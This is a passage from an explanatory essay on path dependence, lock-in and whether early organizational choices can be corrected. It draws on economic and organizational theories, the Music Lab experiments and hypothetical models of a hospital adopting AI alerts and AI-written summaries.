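Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for early events to decide the long-run outcome. An urn with ten maroon balls and ten brown ones illustrates why they are not necessary. Someone draws nineteen balls, throwing each one away, then repeatedly draws and replaces the last ball. Each of the first nineteen draws makes its own colour less likely next time, which is the opposite of self-reinforcement. Yet every draw from the twentieth on gives the same colour, and the early draws help decide which.

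Self-reinforcement is also not sufficient to make the outcome depend on early choices. Page constructs another urn in which drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but brown gains so much more from each draw that it takes over in every run. The car market may have worked the same way. Around 1900, petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, but Page believes petrol would have won however often history was rerun. Nobody can test that judgement, but the urn is enough to prove the logical point. If every hospital in a group uses the same alert, that does not show that a different alert could have won.

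Page argues that early events usually matter because constraints make one choice exclude another. He imagines a salesperson who repeatedly visits people to sell them one of two kinds of typewriter. If each sale makes that kind more valuable to other people and doesn't affect the value of the other, early sales of one kind don't hold back the other. In his example with five buyers, everyone eventually owns both. Early sales matter when buying one kind makes the other less valuable, for instance because few people need two typewriters. Increasing returns then amplify the effect.

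Arthur's model already contains this constraint, because each adopter picks only one technology. So Page and Arthur disagree more about which part of the process to call the cause than about how the process works. The difference still matters in practice. If Aldermere's wards could run both alert tools, a lead for A would not shut out B. The obstacles are the budget and the nurses' attention, since a nurse answering one system's alerts has less time for the other's. Paying for a second licence and some extra staff time might keep the hospital's options open better than trying to weaken the habits around the first tool.

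Page also distinguishes between affecting the next outcome and affecting the long run. Suppose Aldermere starts with a threshold of 60 and its twin with 65, and each hospital has a 10% chance each year of switching to the other setting. After ten years, Aldermere has a 55% chance of being at 60 and its twin has a 45% chance, so the starting point hardly matters. Page uses the ergodic theorem, under which the effect of the starting point always fades if there are finitely many possible states, the chances of moving between them stay the same, and every state can be reached from every other.

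That can take a long time. If the yearly chance of switching were 1%, Aldermere would still have a 91% chance of being at 60 after ten years. If self-reinforcement lowers the chance of switching each year, the effect of the starting setting may never disappear. For example, if that chance begins at 10% and halves every year, Aldermere's probability of being at 60 settles at about 83%. Whether the twins' initial difference lasts therefore depends largely on whether a setting gets harder to change with each year of use.

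### Two models of AI adoption

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who must decide how carefully to check an AI system's work. Hila revises Arthur's equation so that the value of a way of working, such as handing tasks to AI with little checking, is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

Here n is the number of people who work this way, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort required, and r is the benefit of doing what others do. In Arthur's basic model adoption only adds value, whereas in Hila's quality falls as n rises, because unnoticed errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results.

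Suppose Aldermere's nurses can stop checking the AI-written summaries. Let the effort C be 1 and the quality start at 90, falling by half a point for each nurse who stops checking. If r is 1, the value to a nurse is 90 when nobody has stopped and 110 when 40 have, even though quality has fallen to 70. More nurses would therefore stop checking as the summaries got worse. If r is only 0.3, the value falls to 82 when 40 have stopped, so stopping becomes less attractive as more nurses do it. The outcome depends on whether the benefit of conforming grows faster than quality declines, and Hila measures neither.

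Hila assumes that quality declines, but states this assumption in two incompatible ways. Under the condition given with the equation, quality falls at every level of adoption, but according to the text it may rise at first and fall only past a threshold. If the second version is right, Aldermere could safely let nurses skip some checks, but would need to find the threshold.

Hila uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why careful people would go along with careless use. In this game, each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. A nurse who checks every summary finishes later than colleagues who do not, and one nurse's checking does little to raise the hospital's overall standard. Hila assumes that the payoffs have this structure. The paper also describes two better outcomes. In one, a minority of careful users keeps checking,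 and in the other, institutions impose rules and audits. The model shows that lock-in to careless use is possible, but gives no estimate of how likely it is.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, ask when an organization that wants to minimize its costs would replace a person with AI. Their answer is that it would do so when

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

C′ and R′ are the AI's cost and risk, C and R are the person's, and λ here measures how much the organization cares about risk. The AI's cost includes a share of its development cost, and that share shrinks as more organizations use the AI.

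For example, suppose that a nurse who reviews alerts costs 100 a year and an AI reviewer costs 80 to run, with risk included in both figures. Developing the AI costs another 2,000 a year, split equally among the hospitals that use it. With 50 hospitals, each one's share is 40, so the AI costs 120 and the nurses stay. With 200 hospitals, the share falls to 10, so the AI costs 90 and the rule favours replacing the nurses. Adoption by some hospitals can make the AI cheaper for others, if the supplier passes on the saving.

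Banerjee and Singh present all their results as conditional. Their central assumption, which they call a "maintained modeling premise", is that the cost of AI rises no faster with its capability than the cost of a person rises with skill. The replacement rule alone also cannot establish lock-in, because it compares costs at one moment and has no separate term for the cost of switching. If the AI became riskier next year, the same rule could favor bringing the nurses back. The Danish managers who dismissed their secretaries found that reversing such a decision takes time and money. Adding such costs to a model can make replacement irreversible, but the conclusion then depends on their size.

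### Keeping an alternative in use

If a choice reinforces itself, an order from senior management may not be enough to change it. Sydow and colleagues advise managers to identify what reinforces the choice and interrupt it. They consider a path broken only when the organization has at least one better alternative that it could really adopt. Like Dekker, they recommend bringing in an outside perspective.

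The best way to change an entrenched choice depends on what keeps it in place. Where coordination keeps a rule in place, each ward waits until it is sure the others will move, so agreeing on a common date may work better than persuading wards one by one. Change is harder where staff have become skilled with the old tool, because that skill does not carry over easily. They may need extra support with the new tool, such as more training time, until they catch up.

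In the ward model, a ward that prefers B needs a little over 2 points of extra benefit to choose it when A leads by 11 wards, and a little over 40 when A leads by 30. Each ward that joins A raises this subsidy by 2 points, so keeping B on a few wards from the beginning takes a smaller subsidy than bringing it back later.

Aldermere could similarly preserve its nurses' own skills by having one ward continue full rounds without the alert. Other wards could then learn from people who still practise, which is more useful than a written procedure that nobody has followed for years. But nurses who moved between wards would have to remember which ones had the alert, and a nurse who expected it on the ward without one might miss a patient who was getting worse.

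## The view that most early choices can be corrected

Keeping one ward without the alert costs money and carries its own risk, so Aldermere would have little reason to do it if the hospital could simply change its mind later. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), argue that people rarely stay with a poor choice once they know of a better one that is worth the cost of switching. They accept that early choices often last, but they object that other economists have lumped several kinds of persistence together, so that common, harmless cases make a rare and damaging one seem likely.

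### Three degrees of path dependence

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts and does no harm. Someone might part their hair on the left on a whim, then do so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the choice because it turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody knew that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, the error was avoidable, because people chose or kept the worse option when a better one was feasible and somebody knew about it.

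Aldermere's threshold of 60 could be an example of any of these. If 60 and 65 work equally well, and the hospital keeps 60 for ten years because it has planned its staffing around that number, the case is first-degree, because only the hospital's history explains the setting and no patient is worse off.

Or the alert may be so new that nobody has good data on it. After three years, the hospital learns that a threshold of 50 would have caught more patients with only a few more false alarms. This case is second-degree because the managers regret the three years at 60 but could not have chosen better with what anyone knew at the start.

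The path dependence would be third-degree if the project team had run the alert silently for a month before launch and a setting of 50 had worked better, but the team had left it at 60 because nobody read the results.

A regrettable choice can become an avoidable error. Once the hospital knows that 50 is better, it should change the setting if the benefit exceeds the cost of retraining staff and redrawing the staffing plan. If the change is worth making but the setting is still 60 a year later, that extra year is third-degree path dependence. If the change would cost more than it is worth, Liebowitz and Margolis would not call staying at 60 a mistake.

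They are less clear about a hospital that could have tested the alert on its own patients but never did. In their main text, they treat an error as avoidable if somebody could have obtained the information, but in a footnote they place cases where people could have paid for more knowledge under the second degree. Many hospitals may be ambiguous cases of this kind, since Stanford's check on its own patients was possible but not compulsory.

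Liebowitz and Margolis hold that only an avoidable error supports a claim of market failure. Persistence that harms no one does not qualify. Neither does an unforeseeable error, because a regulator or central planner would also have lacked the knowledge that buyers lacked and would have done no better. They adopt the economist Oliver Williamson's standard, under which a critic must name a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of organizing the change.

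These degrees sort cases by blame and don't measure damage. A hospital whose error was unforeseeable may miss as many patients as one whose error was avoidable. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that the economists whom Liebowitz and Margolis criticize were mostly interested in cases where people could not foresee the results. Paul David had argued that lock-in may come before anyone knows which option is better. If such early lock-in leaves Aldermere and its twin with different margins, the early choice still mattered.

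### Why avoidable errors may be rare

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that lock-in to a worse option is rare because people have a financial incentive to correct it. Those who would gain from a better option should be willing to pay for it, so somebody can profit by arranging the change.

They apply this to Arthur's example, in which everyone picks technology A because it is initially worth 10 and technology B only 4, although B gains value faster. If a company owned B, it could pay early adopters to choose it and charge later ones more. The table shows the calculation, assuming nobody has yet adopted A, so A is still worth 10.

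| Adopters of B | Value of B to each | Value of A to each | B's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4 | 10 | pays each 6 |
| 11–20 | 7 | 10 | pays each 3 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 10 | breaks even |
| 31–40 | 13 | 10 | charges each 3 |
| 41–50 | 16 | 10 | charges each 6 |

The owner pays out 90 to the first 20 adopters and has earned it back by the fiftieth. Each adopter after that brings a profit. A's owner could also pay people, but would have less to spend. With 100 adopters, A would be worth 1,450 in total and B 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, apparently because they counted an eleventh group of ten.)

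The scheme works only if the owner knows roughly how the values will grow. On Liebowitz and Margolis's account, a persistent avoidable error therefore requires two unlikely things at once. Somebody must know enough to choose correctly yet pass up the profit, and the adopters must know only what they would get by adopting next. With a new AI product, though, quite possibly nobody knows how the values will grow. The owner then has no reason to subsidize anyone, and a bad outcome would be unforeseeable, so it would not be an avoidable error.

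Their main historical case is videotape. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its paperback-sized cassettes at first held one hour of recording. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette with room for more tape, and the VHS machines that RCA began selling in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the common claim that the worse format won. They cite four reviews of picture quality in a consumer magazine: two favoured VHS, one favoured Betamax and one found no difference.

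The case is good evidence that buyers can overturn an early lead. It is weaker evidence about hospitals, because buyers could easily compare recording times, which RCA's advertisement listed with the price and little else. A hospital can't learn from a brochure how many of an alert's errors the nurses on a particular ward will catch three years later.

The evidence on the QWERTY keyboard is more mixed. David repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak layout recovered the cost within ten days. If that were true, keeping QWERTY would be a clear, avoidable error. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed this claim rested on dubious experiments, and that they cited studies putting Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. But he adds that they never dealt with David's point about the typing schools. They may be right that typists lost little by keeping QWERTY but wrong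 that history had little to do with its dominance.

In their later summary, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) also write that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes have no empirical support in private markets, but that less is known about nonmarket settings. Aldermere buys its alert in a market, but inside the hospital, a ward that would benefit from a different threshold cannot normally pay the other wards to accept it.

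### Path creation

In *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010) put more weight on what people inside an organization do. They were replying to Vergne and Durand, whose definition allows only an outside shock to end lock-in. Garud and colleagues think this leaves people with nothing to do but wait for the shock.

In their view, people help create the starting conditions by deciding which parts of the past to build on. Aldermere's managers could describe the preset 60 as hospital policy or as a placeholder until they have three months of data. The number is the same either way, but staff who see it as a placeholder are probably more likely to collect evidence about it.

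Garud and colleagues also doubt that many beginnings are accidental. Vergne and Durand call it luck that the inventor William Shockley returned to Palo Alto in the 1950s, an early step in the growth of Silicon Valley. Garud and colleagues reply that Shockley had tried several times to find suitable investors on the East Coast, and that Frederick Terman, who drew him to Palo Alto, was determined to build an electronics industry near Stanford. An outsider often cannot tell whether people were lucky or had prepared for the opportunity.

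Self-reinforcement can also be deliberate. Sun Microsystems used several reinforcing mechanisms to spread its Java technology, and Microsoft publicly ignored Java at first, then embraced it to undermine it. A manager at Aldermere could do something similar by publishing the errors that nurses catch each month, so that every catch encourages other nurses to look for errors.

Garud and colleagues regard lock-in as a temporary pause in a process that people continue to shape. If an organization fears getting stuck, they advise it to set up routines in advance for challenging accepted beliefs, as the technology company Infosys did. Aldermere might ask a different doctor each quarter to argue against the current threshold.

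The claim that lock-in is temporary is hard to refute because nearly every technology is eventually replaced. But eventual replacement doesn't help a patient who deteriorates in the fourth year of a setting that lasts ten. Garud and colleagues themselves accept that people can be stuck in a situation they would all prefer to leave, and that they may need outside help. Their examples also come largely from successful innovators such as 3M, where staff turned a weak glue into Post-it Notes. Examples from companies where people tried to change course and failed might be less encouraging.

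A recent history of QWERTY supports part of their argument. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) attributes the layout to deliberate design and to strategies for competition and intellectual property. If this is right, QWERTY did not begin by accident, but later typists could still have found it difficult to switch to another layout.

### When different starts lead to the same place

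Early choices would also matter less if organizations with different starting points faced the same pressures. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) traces several major accidents to the same pressures to save money and effort that Cook and Rasmussen later described in hospitals.

Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, trucks carried excess loads, passenger numbers were too high, and managers were pressing the crew for time. People in separate parts of the system made these decisions, and none of them could see how much the others had already reduced the ship's stability. Rasmussen concludes that when many people's decisions have made an accident likely in this way, preventing one trigger usually means another will cause it later.

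His argument suggests that the two hospitals' margins could converge. In a hypothetical case, Aldermere's nurses begin by catching 60% of the alert's errors and the twin's staff catch 80%. Budgets and workload pull both rates towards 50%, closing a third of the remaining distance each year. After five years, Aldermere is at 51% and its twin at 54%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to less than 3, and both hospitals are less safe than when they started.

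Rasmussen adds that people often adapt to a safety improvement in ways that cancel its benefit. Staff who know that a physician also receives each alert might respond to it more slowly. He therefore recommends making the limits of safe work visible and letting people practise near them, because a wide margin that nobody can see is likely to shrink under pressure.

But two organizations can approach the limit at the same speed with very different consequences. Airlines had a shared reason to grease the MD-83's jackscrew less often, but a design with a backup might have survived the same neglect. Rasmussen notes that safety depends on how abruptly control is lost and how much room remains to recover. Early choices can affect both, as Aldermere's choice to put an alert inside its record system does.

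Rasmussen's evidence comes partly from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. These reports leave out organizations that came under similar pressure and stayed safe, so they cannot show how often such pressure leads to disaster.

### The choices that led nowhere

The same gap in the evidence weakens the argument that small early choices decide outcomes. Investigators who blame an accident on an early decision do not usually study organizations that made the same decision and had no accident.

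In *The imperfections of accident analysis*, Hollnagel and Macleod (2019) argue that finding a cause is a social and psychological process that can never be completely free of bias. Nobody can specify working conditions in full, so people continually make approximate adjustments, which are why work usually goes well and occasionally goes badly. For example, a nurse who finishes helping one patient before answering another's alert has nearly always done the sensible thing. *Improving Learning Through Interactive Case Studies* quotes the 1989 report on the Clapham Junction railway accident, which warned that almost any decision can look worse in "the misleading light of hindsight".

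Studying only accidents could mislead people about default thresholds. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospitals, 600 keep the vendor's preset and 400 choose their own number. Each hospital has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, whatever its threshold. On average, there will be 6 accidents at hospitals with the preset and 4 at the others. An investigator who studies only those accidents might blame the preset, since most of them happened where it was in use. Including the 594 preset hospitals and 396 others that had no accident shows that the rate was 1% in both groups, so the preset made no difference.

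If the preset were dangerous, the same count would show it. With a risk of 2% at hospitals that kept the preset and 0.5% elsewhere, the first group would have 12 accidents and the second 2. The objection is therefore a reason to compare hospitals, not proof that early choices are unimportant. As another precaution, Garud and colleagues suggest studying decisions as people make them, or from notes they wrote at the time, before anyone knows the outcome.

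### The price of keeping a choice open

Correcting a choice later may be cheap only if the hospital has prepared for it. Aldermere could install its alert through a separate connection that other vendors' products can also use, keep its own copy of the alert data, and give staff training that doesn't depend on one product's screens. Suppose this replaceable design costs an extra $100,000 a year and saves $600,000 if the hospital needs to switch vendors.

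If p is the chance of a switch in any year, the average yearly saving is $600,000 × p. The design pays when

600,000 × p > 100,000

so p must be greater than 1/6, or about 17%. At a yearly chance of 25%, the hospital saves $150,000 a year on average and comes out $50,000 ahead. At 10%, it saves only $60,000 and loses $40,000. Over ten years it would spend $1 million to avoid, on average, a single expense of $600,000.

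The right value of p depends on how often hospitals change AI suppliers. The calculation also assumes that managers care only about the average cost. A hospital that could not find $600,000 in a bad year might reasonably pay for the design even at a lower p, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

On these figures, managers who expect about one switch in ten years can reasonably choose the cheaper, less flexible design. If they are later stuck with a poor alert, Liebowitz and Margolis would not count this as a failure, because the managers weighed the alternative and rejected it for a good reason.

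### Harm that the hospital does not pay for

This calculation omits harm to patients. A hospital that can switch easily may stop using a poor alert a year earlier and so miss fewer deteriorating patients. Any dollar value for that harm is debatable, but if avoiding it is worth $400,000 per switch, the total saving rises to $1 million, and the design is worth its cost once the yearly chance of a switch exceeds 10%.

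Between 10% and 17%, the replaceable design would then be a net benefit to society, but the hospital would lose money by buying it. Liebowitz and Margolis count the total benefit to society in their definition of avoidable error, so not buying the design could qualify as one. Their usual remedy also works badly here, because the patients who would gain from the design seldom know which product is monitoring them and have no practical way to pay the hospital for a better one.

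Liebowitz and Margolis recognize that markets can go wrong when the people affected cannot coordinate. But they warn that a problem private buyers cannot solve may have no other solution. A regulator requiring replaceable designs would also have to estimate the harm and the chance of a switch, and could get both wrong.

Correction also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Rasmussen points out that when a system has several layers of protection, weakening one has no immediate visible effect, because the others still work. If Aldermere's nurses began catching fewer of the patients the alert misses, a report on the alert's accuracy would not change. The managers could restore the nurses' rounds at any time, but they would find no reason to in the report.

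### The reply from organizational path dependence

In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) answer one of the main criticisms of their 2009 theory, that path dependence is trivial. They associate this criticism with Liebowitz and Margolis, and reply that they never expected most decisions to become path-dependent. Their theory applies only where a choice sets off self-reinforcement, and lock-in is the exception. The two sides therefore agree more about how common lock-in is than about how much it matters.

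Sydow and colleagues think the ability to change a locked-in practice matters because the practice can work well for years and become harmful when circumstances change. Kodak and Polaroid succeeded with film but did not master the change to digital photography. A threshold of 60 might likewise suit Aldermere's current patients. If the hospital later opens a cancer ward whose patients deteriorate differently, it will need to be able to change the threshold.

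The other criticism is that the theory portrays people as helpless. Sydow and colleagues answer that people act at every stage. Before self-reinforcement begins, people can still reverse their choice. Later, the process continues only because people repeat the same actions, and even a locked-in practice would fade if everybody stopped following it. But Sydow and colleagues do not accept that people can always free themselves by thinking differently. They cite a case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organization with extremely long working hours. Its recruitment, project pricing and meeting schedules had adapted to those hours over time, and each made shorter hours harder to introduce.

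A chief executive could still order a change. Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau tested the effect of such orders in a computer simulation that Sydow and colleagues describe. Formal authority dominated at first, but its influence faded and self-reinforcing behaviour eventually prevailed. Schreyögg worked on both studies and on the theory they support, and a simulation's result depends on how strong its designers make each force, so independent evidence from real organizations would be more convincing. If the result carries over to real organizations, an order to bring back full rounds at Aldermere might last only while somebody enforced it, unless the managers also changed the staffing plan that relies on the alert.

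## Where the three views disagree and how to test them

Liebowitz and Margolis would be more optimistic than Sydow and colleagues about an order to bring back full rounds at Aldermere, because they would expect nurses to keep doing the rounds if they were worth the effort. Dekker would ask who else had adjusted to the fuller rounds. A manager, for example, might have taken them as a reason to stop auditing the alert.

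The table compares the three views on four points.

| Question | Drift into failure | Path dependence | Correctable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do small differences grow? | Some do and others fade | They grow if the choice reinforces itself | They usually shrink, because people notice bad results |
| What keeps a choice in place? | Other people have adjusted their work to it | Each use makes the next one more worthwhile | Switching would cost more than it gained |
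| Could anyone have foreseen the effect? | Rarely, because nobody sees the whole organization | People may foresee that one option will take over, but not which | People mostly avoid the harm they can foresee |
| Can the hospital undo it? | Yes after a small, recent step, less easily once others adapt | Only by interrupting whatever reinforces it | Yes, if the benefit exceeds the cost |

The last column combines two views that expect correction. Liebowitz and Margolis expect it where it is worthwhile, while Garud and colleagues expect it because people keep working on what they have inherited.

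Many observations would fit more than one of the three views. For example, Dekker and the scholars of path dependence both think some small differences grow, so a wide gap between Aldermere and its twin after five years would not show which of them was right.

The disagreement about what keeps a choice in place is also partly about words. Liebowitz and Margolis would count retraining and coordination as switching costs, while Sydow and colleagues treat learning and coordination as mechanisms of self-reinforcement. But self-reinforcement makes the cost of switching rise, while an ordinary switching cost can stay the same for years. If the cost of replacing Aldermere's alert rises from $600,000 in the second year to $2 million in the eighth because more wards, forms and staffing plans depend on it, the choice has probably reinforced itself. It probably hasn't if the cost stays about the same.

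### Fixed outcomes and changed odds

Anyone testing whether small differences grow must first decide what kind of growth to look for. Page warns against confusing sensitivity to initial conditions with what he calls early path dependence. Sensitivity to initial conditions is a property of deterministic systems such as Lorenz's weather program, where the starting point determines everything that follows.

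In early path dependence, early chance events make later events more or less likely but don't determine them. Page's example is the common law. An early ruling influences later ones because courts usually follow precedent, but judges sometimes overturn it.

A hospital's early choices could change the odds in the same way. Imagine that 100 hospitals start with a threshold of 60 and 100 with a threshold of 65. Five years later, 30 of the hospitals that started at 60 have lost most of their safety margin, compared with 20 of those that started at 65. Starting at 60 would then have raised the risk by half. Most of the hospitals that started there would still have avoided the loss, and nobody could have told from the threshold alone which ones would suffer it.

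Differences in odds are hard to detect. With 100 hospitals in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. Researchers would need roughly 300 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual level of statistical significance.

A change in the odds may also fade, because Page argues that history can matter at every moment but not in the long run. He gives the example of early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held the seat in one term depended on who had held it the term before, but over many terms each man held it about equally often.

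Evidence that this year's safety margin depends on last year's does not show that the first day's choices still matter in the tenth year. But an effect that eventually fades can still be serious. A poor threshold that stopped mattering after fifteen years could have harmed patients throughout that time.

### A model with a tipping point

A tipping point is a boundary between starting states that lead to different stable outcomes. A small difference could decide the outcome for hospitals that start near the boundary and hardly matter for those that start far from it.

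Let x be the share of AI outputs, such as Aldermere's AI-written summaries, that nurses really check instead of clicking past. Suppose nurses check more when most of their colleagues do, because errors come up in conversation and skipping looks careless. When most colleagues skip the checks, they check less. In each period, the share changes according to

x' = x + 2x(1 − x)(x − 0.5)

The last bracket is positive when nurses check more than half the summaries, so the share rises, and negative when they check less than half, so the share falls. From 0.52, for example, the share rises by 2 × 0.52 × 0.48 × 0.02, or about 0.01, to about 0.53.

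| Period | Start at 0.48 | Start at 0.52 | Start at 0.80 | Start at 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The hospitals that start at 48% and 52% are 4 points apart, but the boundary lies between them, and after nine periods they are at 3% and 97%. The hospitals that start at 80% and 84% are also 4 points apart, and after three periods they are almost identical.

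Right beside the boundary, the gap between two starts grows by about half each period, exponentially, as in the chaotic map. But here only starts on opposite sides of the boundary lead to different outcomes, whereas in the map almost any two nearby starts end up unrelated. Hospitals starting at 60% and 64% would move apart at first, but both would end up checking nearly everything.

The model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured such a boundary in a hospital, and the numbers in the formula were chosen for convenience. Checking on a real ward would also fluctuate. If a flu outbreak cut it from 52% to 47%, it would keep falling, so starting just above the boundary would improve the odds of a good outcome without guaranteeing it.

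In the model, an effect can also outlast its cause. Suppose the boundary was at 50% because the ward was short of staff. After nine periods, Aldermere hires more nurses, which lowers the boundary to 30%, so 0.3 replaces 0.5 in the formula. A hospital at 3% is still far below the boundary, so its share falls to about 1% in the next period. Hysteresis is the term for this failure to return to an earlier state after the cause of the change has gone.

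Earlier hiring would have worked. At the start, when nurses were checking 48% of the summaries, lowering the boundary to 30% would have let that share rise to 87% within three periods. After five periods the share was 35%, still high enough to recover. After six it was 28%, so lowering the boundary to 30% would no longer have been enough. Aldermere would also have needed to push checking above 30% for a while, perhaps with a temporary audit, after which the share would have risen by itself.

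### Parallel worlds in the Music Lab

A case study of one hospital cannot show how a different start would have changed the odds, because the hospital has only one history. In *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, Vergne and Durand (2010) recommend moving away from historical case studies towards simulations, experiments and counterfactual investigation (working out what would have happened if something had gone differently).

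Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several histories of the same market in parallel. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds" and showed them how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

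In all eight worlds, success was more unequal than among people who chose alone. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between groups of people choosing alone. Songs that did best among the people choosing alone rarely did badly in the worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and both the inequality and the variation between worlds increased.

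The experiment showed that when people can see each other's choices, chance can produce different results from the same starting point. It did not test whether a small initial difference grows, because all the worlds started alike. The finding is therefore closer to Page's early path dependence than to sensitivity to initial conditions.

The differences may not have lasted. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. He then correlated the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking among people who chose alone, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the first experiment, the correlations rose from between 0.57 and 0.69 in the earlier half to between 0.73 and 0.81 in the later half. A similar-sized sample of people choosing alone would have had a correlation of 0.79, so by the later half there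 was little left to correct. Across both experiments, the correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. But the experiments ended too early to show whether the worlds would fully converge.

Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, such as two pictures or two pieces of music. At first he made the less appealing option look more popular. In every trial, the more appealing option eventually took a stable lead.

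### When groups lock in

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which other groups often stuck with the wrong answer on some factual questions but never did on others. To explain such mixed results, the paper uses a model in which people choose one after another between options A and B, and the chance of choosing A depends on A's share so far. If 80% have chosen A but only 60% of the next people do, A's share falls. If A is the less appealing option, it can keep a majority only if its share reaches a level above half at which at least that proportion of newcomers also choose it.

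Gelastopoulos and colleagues found that a bare majority can be enough to start this. Suppose that when the options are tied, 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B, a 10-point difference in appeal. If people care about which option is ahead, A's chance of being chosen might rise from 37% when it is just behind to 53% when it is just ahead. This 16-point jump exceeds the 10-point difference, so A can keep a small lead. If the jump were only 6 points, from 42% to 48%, a small lead for A would shrink.

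In theory, A could still lock in with a small jump if large majorities influenced people strongly enough. But this rarely happened in the three experiments that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed, which covered political preferences, matters of fact and matters of taste. Their result suggests it would be useful to measure whether nurses at Aldermere become much more likely to skip a check once they know that just over half of their colleagues skip it.

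None of these experiments included an organization that depends on its earlier choices. A visitor to Music Lab lost nothing by downloading an unpopular song, whereas a ward that uses a different alert from the others may find it harder to share nurses. Van de Rijt limits his claim to settings where being unpopular does not make an option less valuable, so his results are not evidence against Arthur's model of the wards. Listeners could also tell whether they liked a song, but nurses cannot directly observe a ward's safety margin, which probably makes a hospital's errors harder to correct.

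Unlike Music Lab, a hospital has managers who can order a change. Salganik and colleagues also say their site differed from a real music market, where advertising and reviews probably make social influence much stronger. Their experiment is therefore more useful to hospital researchers as a design to copy than as an estimate of how far two hospitals would diverge.

### Starting hospitals with one difference

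Researchers have also randomized initial conditions in real settings. In an experiment van de Rijt describes, he and his colleagues randomly gave new projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter zero, one or four donations. Projects given four donations went on to collect about eight times as many as those given none. But they did not do significantly better than projects given one, and the three groups did not differ in how many projects reached their funding goal. Stony Brook University's *study shows success breeds success* likewise reports that greater initial success did not produce greater later success. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports a field experiment on political petitions in which earlier signatures attracted new ones, but only to a small extent.

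A similar trial could recruit hospitals that are about to install the same alert and have no reason to prefer a threshold of 60 or 65. The researchers would pair hospitals with similar patients and staffing. In half the pairs, a coin toss would decide which hospital got 60 and which got 65. In the other pairs, both hospitals would get 60. Each year, the researchers would count the patients the alert missed and how many of them the nurses noticed in time.

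The pairs with equal thresholds show how much hospitals diverge by chance alone. If those pairs differ by 12 percentage points on average after five years, and the pairs with unequal thresholds differ by 13, the threshold hardly mattered. If the unequal pairs differ by 25 points, something has probably amplified the difference. A difference that appeared in the first year and disappeared by the fifth would support the view that people correct their choices.

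The hospitals would have to be free to change their thresholds, since holding them constant would prevent the correction the researchers were looking for. The researchers would then compare hospitals by their starting thresholds, regardless of any later changes.

Telling drift from self-reinforcement would also require recording how the difference grew. Under self-reinforcement, the threshold should become harder to change with each year of use. In Dekker's account, the margin should shrink most where other people have adjusted to the alert, for instance by cutting rounds. Notes managers wrote on the first day would show which effects they had foreseen.

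Hospitals with similar patients and staffing may still have different habits. In *When Order Affects Performance*, Bednar and Page (2018) argue that people carry behaviour learned under old rules into new ones. For example, in 1894 Horace Plunkett encouraged the Irish to copy Germany's rural credit cooperatives. The Irish cooperatives failed, partly because members would not force their neighbours to repay loans. Similarly, nurses who have learned to click past one kind of warning may do the same with an AI alert. With enough hospitals, random assignment should spread such habits fairly evenly between the groups.

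Bednar and Page also distinguish the effect of the first institution from that of the order in which institutions arrive. In their model, when old behaviour carries over very strongly, the first institution dominates and the order matters less. Separating the two effects in hospitals would take at least three changes, because with only two, whichever came first would also determine the order. For example, all the hospitals could begin with the alert, then half could add AI-written summaries followed by an AI scheduling tool, while the other half added them in the reverse order.

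### Reversing a choice

Another trial could test whether Aldermere would catch up with its twin if it copied the twin's choices late. Some hospitals would send alerts to both a nurse and a physician from the start. A second group would start with the nurse alone and add the physician later, and a third would send alerts only to the nurse throughout.

If the late adopters soon matched the margin of the hospitals that included a physician from the start, the choice was correctable. A lasting gap would be evidence of hysteresis. The late adopters might also catch up only while managers enforced the new rule.

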